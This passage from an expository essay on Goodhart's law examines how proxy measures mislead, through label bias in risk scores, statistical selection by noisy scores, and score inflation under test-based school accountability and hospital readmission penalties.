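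The duty to identify tools fits label bias badly, because it depends on a tool's inputs. Impact Pro would fall under the duty because its inputs included age and sex, but Obermeyer's team found bias by race, which wasn't an input. A cost predictor that used only past diagnoses and bills might fall outside the duty, unless a diagnosis counts as a measure of disability. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital would need some other reason to look for the problem. The National Health Law Program, in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, welcomes the rule but notes that many tools used in health care fall outside its definition, and that much will depend on how much effort counts as reasonable.

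In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down part of the wider 2024 regulation in a ruling on gender identity. The department said the core protections remained in effect. There is little public evidence of how many hospitals still used cost-trained scores in 2025 or 2026, so the rule's effect on them is hard to judge.

### When an extra input makes the prediction worse

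Obermeyer's repair requires a better label, which is often unavailable. Giving the program more information about each person does not reliably compensate for a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is biased, an extra input can improve the prediction of the proxy and worsen the prediction of the goal. The usual advice to include every available input, on the grounds that training will give useless ones little weight, can therefore fail.

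Their main example is the risk scores that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain someone who has been arrested. The goal is to predict future crime, but the label is future arrests. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. Assume that the neighbourhood has no effect on how people behave, only on how often the police catch them. Then:

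1. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest.
2. People's past behaviour is some guide to their future behaviour, so this person will probably commit fewer offences in future too.
3. Even so, this person is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there.

If the program's inputs include the neighbourhood, it will correctly raise this person's predicted arrests. A judge who reads the score as a prediction of crime will then mistake the less dangerous of the two people for the more dangerous one.

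The general theorem compares two programs that both predict the proxy M. One uses a set of features X, and the other uses X and an extra feature Z. Let M̂ be the prediction of the program with the extra feature, and measure each program's mean squared error on the goal V. Then

(error on V with Z) − (error on V without Z) = G − 2C

G is the amount by which Z reduces the error on the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between M̂ and V among people with the same X. It is positive if, among those people, the ones with higher predictions tend to have higher values of the goal.

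So every improvement on the proxy increases the program's error on the goal, unless the changes in its predictions follow the goal closely enough to make up for it. If C is zero or negative, the extra feature increases that error whenever it changes the predictions.

C is hard to interpret directly, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a simpler condition that applies when the prediction changes linearly with Z. The engineers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z rises with the proxy but falls with the goal, or the reverse. The arrest example meets this condition because heavier policing goes with more future arrests and less future crime.

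The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the straight-line case, let c be the average rise in the proxy for each extra unit of Z among people with the same X, and let v be the corresponding rise in the goal. If s² is the average variance of Z among these people, then G = c²s² and C = cvs², so the error on the goal changes by

s² · c · (c − 2v)

When c is positive, this is a loss whenever v is less than half of c. So an input can be positively linked to both the proxy and the goal and still do harm, if its link to the goal is much weaker.

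In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give formulas that put numbers on the arrest example. They scale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both policing and behaviour raise arrests with a strength of 0.4, past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Among people with equal past arrests, the covariance of policing with future arrests is then +0.310, and its covariance with future behaviour is −0.064. The resulting mean squared errors are:

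| Inputs | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

When the program includes the neighbourhood, it predicts arrests better but predicts behaviour worse than if it gave everyone the same score. It also ranks people less accurately, with the correlation between the score and future behaviour dropping from 0.16 to 0.03.

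If living in a heavily policed neighbourhood also goes with more crime, the neighbourhood becomes a useful input once that link is strong enough. With the other values unchanged, the signs are opposite only while the strength of the link (β in the paper) is below about 0.09, but including the neighbourhood raises the error on behaviour until β reaches about 0.38.

### Why independent noise is harmless here

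None of this happens if the proxy is the goal plus random error unrelated to any of the inputs. Suppose clerks sometimes mistype the number of offences, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the neighbourhood or anything else the program knows. Among people with the same X, the mistakes are then unrelated to Z, so Z has the same relationship with the proxy as with the goal. In the formula above, v equals c, and the change in error is −s²c². Adding Z therefore reduces the error on the goal by exactly as much as the error on the proxy.

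Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for any extra features, whether or not the relationship is linear. The advice to include every feature has seemed safe because it is correct for perfect labels and for labels with this kind of noise. When the label is arrests, however, the error depends on policing, which varies by neighbourhood. A program that is given the neighbourhood can therefore learn to predict the error along with the goal.

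### Tests on arrest and health records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One program predicted new arrests from a person's age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows how many offences these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions about the link between district and crime. Adding the district made predictions of crime worse if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It improved the predictions only if they offended considerably more.

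Neither the simulation nor the arrest records can establish which assumption is true. An engineer can use the data to calculate how an input relates to the proxy, but needs other evidence to learn how it relates to the goal, such as a small sample with better labels or knowledge of how the police work. Neighbourhoods may well differ in crime as well as in policing. Evidence that the police treat the same behaviour differently in different places doesn't show how much the behaviour itself differs.

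Obermeyer's team had measured both cost and illness. They could not publish patients' records, but they had released an artificial dataset with similar statistical relationships. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two programs to predict future cost. They compared how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each program would enrol. The larger program had 150 inputs covering current health, past spending and demographic details, including race. The smaller one had only the 128 on current health.

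The smaller program enrolled more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places were available. Past spending predicts future spending very well, partly because someone who has trouble getting care one year tends to have trouble the next. Without data on past spending, the smaller program had to rely on illness to predict cost, which brought its ranking closer to a ranking by need.

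The comparison doesn't reproduce Optum's product, which never used race, and artificial records may lack some of the patterns in real ones. Removing the 22 inputs also did not change the biased label. When sick patients went without care, their low bills still lowered the predicted cost of everyone with a similar medical history.

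## Selecting people by grades

A proxy can mislead even if it isn't biased against any group. When a university admits only the applicants with the highest grades, it favours people with high ability, but also people whose grades were raised by other things. This happens even if no applicant reacts to the admissions rule, for example by studying harder or cheating. How much it matters depends on how closely the proxy follows the goal and on how large its rare errors can be.

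### What grades measure

In 2015 Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, with 105,185 participants, to estimate how closely school grades follow scores on intelligence tests. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* (Gygi, Hagmann-von Arx and colleagues, 2017) gives the raw correlation as 0.44. Roth's team raised the estimate to 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and for samples in which intelligence varied unusually little. The corrected figure was higher in middle and high school (0.54 to 0.58) than in elementary school (0.45), perhaps because younger pupils can more easily make up for lower intelligence through practice. These figures predate homework written by AI.

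A correlation of 0.54 means that intelligence accounts for 29% of the variation in grades (0.54 squared). Self-control and motivation account for some of the rest, because a grade reflects months of work, unlike a standardised test taken in one sitting. In *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2025) used an American survey from the 1960s that followed about 35,000 high school students until they had finished college. College grades had a correlation of 0.32 with general mental ability and 0.17 with conscientiousness, and the two together predicted grades better than either alone. The researchers expected hard work to raise grades more for abler students, but found no sign of this.

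Whether conscientiousness counts as error depends on the goal. If a university wants students who will hand in their essays, it is useful that grades reward diligence. Cucina and colleagues cite a large study in which high school grades predicted first-year college grades about as well as the SAT, the American admissions test (correlations of 0.370 and 0.367), and the two combined predicted them better than either alone (0.468). A mathematics department looking for unusual talent might see the same diligence as noise, which was the worry about the A* grade.

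Intelligence tests are also proxies. Gygi's team gave four of them to children in Switzerland. Each test was highly consistent internally, with a reliability of at least 0.92, but among the 54 children the team followed up, the correlations between tests were only 0.63 to 0.80. The sample is small, but the gap illustrates the difference between a score on one test and intelligence itself.

### Regression to the mean

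Let V be intelligence and M be grades, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ. Suppose that they are jointly normal, meaning that V, M and every weighted sum of them follow a bell curve. Now subtract from V the part that M predicts:

R = V − ρM

The covariance of R with M is ρ − ρ = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so R averages zero whatever a person's grades are. It follows that

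E[V | M = m] = ρm

and, for everyone whose grades are above a cut-off c,

E[V | M > c] = ρ · E[M | M > c]

To be in the top 1% for grades, an applicant must score at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The average grade in that group, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it, which is 0.0267/0.01, or 2.67. Multiplying by 0.54 gives an average intelligence of 1.44 standard deviations above the mean. On the IQ scale, where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, this is 122. If the university could select the top 1% for intelligence directly, their average IQ would be 140.

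| Share admitted | Average IQ, selecting by grades | Average IQ, selecting by intelligence | Correlation of grades with intelligence among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 106 | 112 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 114 | 126 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 122 | 140 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 127 | 151 | 0.16 |

Only about 15% of the people in the top 1% for grades are also in the top 1% for intelligence. Even these figures slightly overstate how well grades select for intelligence, because the correlation of 0.54 is corrected for measurement error, while an admissions office has to use uncorrected grades. With the raw correlation of 0.44, the average IQ of people in the top 1% for grades would be 118.

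This is regression to the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the regressional effect and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. But the effect is fairly mild. Although the students' average IQ is lower than their grades would lead one to expect, it rises in the table with every step towards stricter selection. The same formula applies to intelligence tests. If the correlations in Gygi's sample held in general, children in the top 1% on one test would average between 125 and 132 on another.

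### Why grades look useless after admission

The last column of the table shows range restriction, the weakening of a correlation in a group that has already been selected. In the top 1%, everyone has excellent grades, so the standard deviation of grades falls from 1 to 0.31. The remainder R isn't related to grades, so its standard deviation stays at 0.84. Small differences in grades are then only weak evidence of who is more intelligent.

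A university that studied only its own students might find a correlation of 0.20 and decide to ignore grades in future. This would be a mistake, since the correlation is low largely because the university selected on grades in the first place. If r is the correlation among admitted students and k is the standard deviation of grades among all applicants divided by that among admitted students, the correlation among all applicants is

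r·k / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

With r = 0.196 and k = 3.21, the formula gives back 0.54. It assumes that the university looked only at grades and that the relationship is the same above and below the cut-off. Colleges also consider tests, essays and other things, and Cucina and colleagues warn that the simple correction can then be too small. They used a more elaborate correction based on the full survey of more than 300,000 students, including those who never went to college.

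Range restriction can also distort comparisons between age groups. Gygi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found intelligence to be more closely related to achievement in elementary school than later on, the opposite of what Roth's team found. The proposed explanation for the earlier result was that the range of pupils narrows in the higher grades.

### When harder selection backfires

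Suppose a university has a much better measure than grades. It equals V exactly, except that a computer fault adds 20 standard deviations to 1 in 1,000 records at random. Its overall correlation with V is 0.85. The table compares the average V, in standard deviations, of the people each measure would select.

| Share selected | Grades (correlation 0.54) | Measure with rare faults (correlation 0.85) |
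|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 1.82 | 0.00 |

The faulty records always rank highest. They make up 1% of the top tenth, where they do little harm, and 10% of the top 1%, but they fill the top 0.1% completely. Because the faults occurred at random, the people in that last group are no better than average, and a university that selected only the top 0.1% would do no better than if it had chosen people at random.

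Raising the cut-off removes the people just above it, which improves the group's average V only if those people are below that average. In this example, the average peaks at 2.44, when the university takes the top 0.84%. If it takes a smaller share, it turns away people with a V of 2.44 or more and keeps the faulty records.

The correlation over the whole population doesn't show whether this will happen. That depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A normally distributed error is about 290 times less likely to exceed six standard deviations than five. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², an error above six is only about 1.4 times less likely than one above five. Someone with an extreme score therefore probably has a high V and some luck if errors are normal, but most likely has an ordinary V and one huge error if huge errors are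 only slightly rarer than large ones.

### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for M = V + e, where the error e is usually independent of V. They study how the correlation between M and V among the top scorers changes as selection gets stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, because further selection can then do harm. These results are part of the mathematical work behind Maier and colleagues' call for a limit on optimisation.

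| Goal V | Error e | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly, and average V keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Weak: average V levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Strong: average V rises, then falls back to the population average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than V's | The correlation approaches 1 |
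| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than V's | Strong: the correlation turns negative |

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. The chance of an error larger than x falls by the same factor with each unit added to x, so raising the cut-off reduces the chances of strong and weak candidates in the same proportion, and the mix of people above it stops changing. In a power law, the chance falls as a fixed power of x, as in the 1/x² example, and a higher cut-off reduces strong candidates' chances by a larger proportion. Someone with a V of 0.9 needs a slightly smaller error than someone with a V of 0.1, but when both need an error of about 50, their chances are almost the same.

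The fourth row shows that a proxy with very large errors can still work well if the goal varies even more. Statisticians had studied a similar question since the 1970s, as *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) recounts. When an observation conflicts with prior expectations, the shapes of their distributions determine whether to discard the observation or the expectations.

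El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit: the share of candidates selected should not fall below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. For a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about half of all candidates, for 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule this is far too strict. It comes from cases like the third row, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal also follows a power law, problems start only when selection is much stricter. For the measure with rare faults, the limit would be 63% of candidates, although selection kept improving the group until the top 0.84%.

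A negative correlation among the top scorers doesn't always mean the selection has gone too far. In the top 10% by the measure with rare faults, the correlation is −0.17 because the few faulty records have enormous scores but only average V. Yet going from the top 10% to the top 1% still raises mean V from 1.74 to 2.43.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) avoids this problem by basing its definitions on the average of V. In the strong form, average V falls to its lowest possible value as selection gets stricter. In the weak form, it stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum. The paper adds a benign form, in which the correlation among top scorers goes to zero but average V still approaches its maximum. Selection by grades is benign if grades and intelligence are jointly normal.

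Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. For normal variables, dependence changes the numbers but not the outcome. They then construct a case in which the candidates with the largest errors mostly have V near zero, its minimum. Selecting by M then pushes average V towards zero, which is worse than choosing at random. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes average V fall faster, because an error of a given size then requires a V even closer to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example, in which V has no minimum and its average falls without limit.

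When errors are independent, average V can't fall below the population average in this way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has a heavy tail (one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, average V returns to the population average as the cut-off rises. The proof requires a slightly stronger definition of "heavy". If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential curve and V has no upper limit, average V grows without limit.

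### Luck that lasts

Selection often happens in rounds, as when a student passes one examination after another. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates this with 50 firms, half of them skilled. A firm's performance is its luck, plus 1 if it is skilled. In each round the worst 10% drop out and new firms replace them. If luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck is heavy-tailed and each firm keeps the same luck for life, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly half.

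The reason is the same as before, and the shares of skilled firms can be calculated directly from their model. If luck is normally distributed, 76% of the firms that perform above 1 are skilled, as are 94% of those above 3. With the heavy-tailed luck they used (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), those figures fall to 67% and 59%, and only 53% of firms above 10 are skilled. In the later rounds, nearly all the surviving firms have had extraordinary luck.

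If each firm's luck is drawn anew every round, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rises with every round, however heavy the tail of the distribution of luck. This is because a firm has to pass many separate tests, and one very lucky draw helps it in only one. Unusually favorable exam questions are this kind of luck. A second exam will usually reveal it, but does much less to correct for an advantage that the student has in every exam.

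### Which scores have heavy tails

School grades probably don't have heavy-tailed errors. They have a maximum, so no error can add 20 standard deviations, and averaging over many pieces of work reduces the effect of any single error. The maximum also means that a university can't use grades to choose among applicants who all have top marks.

Uneven marking can make selection worse even when the errors have no heavy tail. *A normative theory of luck* describes March's 1991 model of competition, in which the best performer among very many firms is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Something similar can happen with schools. Suppose two schools of equal size have equally able pupils, but the marking errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 at the first school and 1.5 at the second, in units of V. If a university admits everyone with M above 3, 93% of those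 admitted come from the second school. Their average V is about 1.2, compared with 2.7 for the few from the first.

Heavy tails are more plausible in scores with no ceiling, such as medical bills, earnings, or citations to a scientist's work. But a heavy-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is heavy-tailed, because a few scientists may really contribute hundreds of times more than the typical one. It is safer to infer a light-tailed error from a light-tailed score. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models (programs trained on human judgements to score an AI system's answers) mostly looked light-tailed. They take this as a strong sign that the errors were light-tailed too, since heavy tails in the goal and the error would rarely cancel out.

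To find out whether extreme scores reflect the goal, researchers need a separate measure of the goal for the people at the top. When earnings are the proxy and ability is the goal, Nordic countries have such a measure, because their armies gave intelligence tests to most young men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records on 59,000 men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Heavy-tailed luck would produce this pattern if it had a large effect on earnings, and so would a large advantage from family background, which Keuschnigg's team also considered.

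Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in similar Finnish data on more than 300,000 men. Average ability rose faster near the top, and the average man in the top 1% of earners scored higher than 80% of those tested. The Finnish data also replaced the very highest wages with a single typical figure, which should have made a steeper rise harder to find. Terviö, working with Bratsberg and Rogeberg, later found the same shape in Norway. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners on the tests.

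Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery in a 2023 draft. One possible cause is that the Finnish figures include business income, while the Swedish ones cover only wages. But in all three countries, the top 1% of earners score only about one standard deviation higher than typical men, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% of test scorers.

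## Effort that moves to what is measured

The last section assumed that the admissions rule would not change how students study. But people change how they work once they know how they will be judged. This can cause trouble even when no one cheats. If an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, employees will spend more time on that part and less on the rest.

### The multitask model

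Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard theory of this shift. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when economic models predicted that they would tie pay to results. They argued that rewards affect how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. One example was the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and pupils' speaking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

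Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between skills that are on the test and skills that aren't. Pupils learn an amount of each equal to the square root of the hours, so the first hour spent on either does more good than the tenth. If the teacher spends h hours on tested skills, then

test score = √h

total learning = √h + √(10 − h)

Splitting the 10 hours evenly between tested and untested skills gives the most learning, 4.47. If only the test score counts, the teacher spends all 10 hours on tested skills. The score then rises 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but total learning falls 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

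Most teachers also care how well their pupils learn untested skills. If a teacher maximises total learning plus b times the test score, where b is the strength of the reward, they will divide their hours between tested and untested skills in the ratio (1 + b)² to 1.

| Strength of reward (b) | Hours on tested skills | Test score | Untested learning | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
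| 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.63 | 1.75 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 3.83 |
| Only the test counts | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

With the teacher's hours fixed, even a weak reward lowers total learning, though by only 2% at b = 0.5. A reward can raise total learning only if it makes the teacher work more. At b = 1, total learning gets back to 4.47 if the teacher's week grows from 10 hours to 11.1. If only the test counts, the week would have to grow to 20 hours. So whether rewards help depends on how much new effort they produce compared with how much they divert.

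Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes pay a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance, which depends on effort and luck. When the employer can't measure the other task at all, and the employee does some of both, the best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much work on one adds to the burden of the other. In the denominator, r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance in the measure due to luck.

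If there is no luck and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the formula reduces to α = 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best reward is 1, the full value of the effort. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If C₁₂ is −0.5, because work on one task makes the other easier, the best reward is 1.5. The argument about teachers' pay is therefore partly about whether drilling arithmetic makes it harder or easier to teach problem-solving. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, α can be negative, which means the employer does best by penalising good results on the measured task, although it values that task too.

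In one extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task. Suppose the employee minds only the total hours, not how they are divided between the tasks, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task goes undone. If the employee enjoys work up to a point, they will put in some hours on a fixed wage and divide them as the employer asks. Any reward for the measured task, however small, would lead the employee to spend all those hours on it. The teacher in the table does have a preference between the tasks, so a small reward moves only some of the hours.

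Holmstrom and Milgrom also found patterns in business that fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their extra sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down.

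### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

If teachers shift their effort to the skills on a particular test, scores on that test will rise more than pupils' learning does. This is called score inflation. Researchers can detect it by giving the same pupils another test of the same subject that their teachers have not prepared them for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor American school district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, and then changed to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to third-grade pupils. The table gives the median school's maths score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the level of a typical pupil seven months into third grade.

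| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, newly introduced | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, after four years of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, no longer in use | 3.83 |

The official results showed schools regaining about six months of learning after the 1987 drop, some of which came from Test B's harder national norms. On Test C, the old test, schools had lost about four months of learning since 1986. About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. After the researchers adjusted for the difference in norms, the median pupil in maths was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but only the 51st on Test C.

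The researchers gave 136 pupils another version of Test B, also with no consequences, to check whether pupils had not tried because the test didn't count. The median was the 78th percentile on both versions. Practice may have helped a little the second time, but a lack of effort is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. The result also suggests that teachers had prepared pupils for the general style and content of Test B, not just its exact questions.

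The evidence for reading was weaker. Pupils who took both tests scored at the 42nd percentile in reading on Test B and the 38th on Test C. Another group took a test that Koretz and colleagues had written to match Test B's content, with some open-ended questions. After an adjustment for the harder format, these pupils scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B in maths and 7 points lower in reading.

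The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the case for score inflation rests on very little evidence, including this one study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The researchers withheld the names because they had promised the district confidentiality, but this makes their work hard to check. Public data from Texas provide a larger test of the claim.

Texas pupils had to pass the state's test to graduate, and their scores affected the evaluations of teachers and head teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared state scores with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils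 gained up to 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of colour together gained 0.15 on NAEP. They appeared to be catching up with white pupils on the state test, but were falling slightly further behind on NAEP.

In fourth-grade maths, by contrast, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, much more than pupils nationally. Their gains on the state test were even larger, and probably reflected both real improvement and score inflation.

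Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes an apparent conflict between Klein's study and another from the same research organisation, in which Grissmer and colleagues had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Grissmer's team compared states on NAEP after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, whereas Klein's team compared Texas's gains on NAEP with its gains on the state's own test. A state can do well on the national test and still have inflated scores on its own.

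Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. A school that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others (school averages correlated at 0.71 to 0.88). But school averages on the state maths test and the other maths test had a correlation of only 0.02. Differences in how much schools drilled for the state test could produce such a low correlation. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.46, and the researchers declined to generalise from a sample they had not chosen to represent the state.

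### What changed in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade who didn't reach minimum scores in reading and maths on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met the national norm in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002, working paper; article published in 2005) used individual pupils' records to study the effects. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than expected from past trends and pupils' backgrounds, and reading scores were about 0.20 higher. Comparable cities in the region had no such rise.

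Chicago pupils also took a state test that the city's new rules did not use. Scores on that test had been rising before the reform and showed no comparable jump afterwards. Jacob concludes that the gains on the Iowa test came mainly from test-specific skills and greater effort in the exam. However, schools had treated the state test as the important one before the reform. If teachers then stopped preparing pupils for it, that would have held down its scores and could have hidden some real improvement.

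Because the city used the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, Jacob could compare pupils' answers to identical questions. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. One would expect this difference if teachers concentrated on the skills that the Iowa test emphasised and that were easiest to teach.

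In reading, scores rose about equally for all types of question, but correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the exam and 6.7 points in the last fifth, even after Jacob allowed for question difficulty. Pupils had apparently become better at working through to the end. Guessing could account for at most 10 to 15% of the gains, and cheating for an extremely small part.

Gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, which didn't count towards promotion or probation. Scores in science and social studies still rose, so the reform does not seem to have made pupils worse at them. Low-achieving pupils gained less in these two subjects than their classmates did, which suggests that schools shifted time towards reading and maths for these pupils in particular.

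### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers also divide their time between pupils. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, raising one pupil's mark from 58 to 61 may add a pass, while raising another's from 20 to 40 adds none. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this kind of incentive across the United States by requiring states to test pupils every year and judge schools by the share who were proficient.

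In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach looked for the effect by comparing Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, under the new law, with the previous year's fifth-graders with similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did better than their predecessors, but the weakest did not, and the results for the strongest were mixed. They found a similar pattern after the city's own reform in 1996.

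Jacob's results for the 1996 reform are partly consistent with this. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates who had scored higher or lower. But a school's earlier results made much more difference to gains than a pupil's own, and the weakest schools gained most. A new curriculum or a longer maths lesson reaches everyone in the class, so schools can't always aim their effort at the pupils whose improvement would help the school most.

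Extra attention to borderline pupils may also raise their scores more than their knowledge. *Measure for Measure* (2014) finds that pressure from proficiency targets had different effects on high-stakes and low-stakes tests, and that it had no effect on inequality between pupils on low-stakes tests of similar reading and maths skills. There was some evidence that schools with the lowest results were the most likely to ration teaching in favour of borderline pupils.

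### Gains that carried over

Accountability did lead to some real learning. *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that already judged schools by their test results before the federal law with states that had to start doing so, where the law should have changed much more. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with no evidence of a gain in reading. The scores came from NAEP rather than the states' own tests, so drilling for a state's test is unlikely to explain the maths gain.

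This is compatible with the evidence of inflation, because the same rise in scores can include both a gain in learning and inflation. In Texas, fourth-grade maths scores improved on both tests, but by more on the state's own. In the worked example, a reward can add hours to the teacher's week and also move hours from one skill to another. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, found signs of both. After the law, school districts spent more, and schools gave more of their teaching time to maths and reading.

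A plausible reason for the lack of a reading gain is that children learn much of their reading at home, so extra lessons may make less difference than in maths. Jacob suggested this as a reason why Chicago's gains were larger in maths. But even NAEP covers only some of what people want from schools. A rise in its maths scores is good evidence that pupils know more maths, but almost no evidence of how curious they are.

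Adult outcomes provide a broader check. Deming, Cohodes, Jennings and Jencks (Education Next, 2015) followed Texas pupils to age 25 and found that disadvantaged pupils did better if their school had fallen just below the state's minimum standard than if it had narrowly met it. Pressure to avoid the lowest rating seems to have helped these pupils. But low-scoring pupils did worse in later life if their school was close to earning a higher rating. Those schools had placed more of them in special education, which could keep their scores out of the rating.

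So the same test can have opposite effects depending on what a school must do to get a better rating. That makes it risky to apply the Texas results elsewhere. According to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), American states' accountability policies now vary even more than they did before the pandemic.

### Penalties for readmissions

In October 2012 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals when too many patients returned within 30 days of discharge. The penalties, which Congress approved in 2010, first applied to heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later rose to as much as 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Frequent readmissions can be a sign of poor treatment or careless discharge. But some patients need to come back, and a patient who dies at home is not counted as a readmission.

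Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that readmission rates fell between 2007 and 2015, from 21.5% to 17.8% for the targeted conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. Changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses account for some of this decline. Hospitals also kept more returning patients under observation, which doesn't count as an admission, but the hospitals with the largest increases in observation were not those with the largest drops in readmissions.

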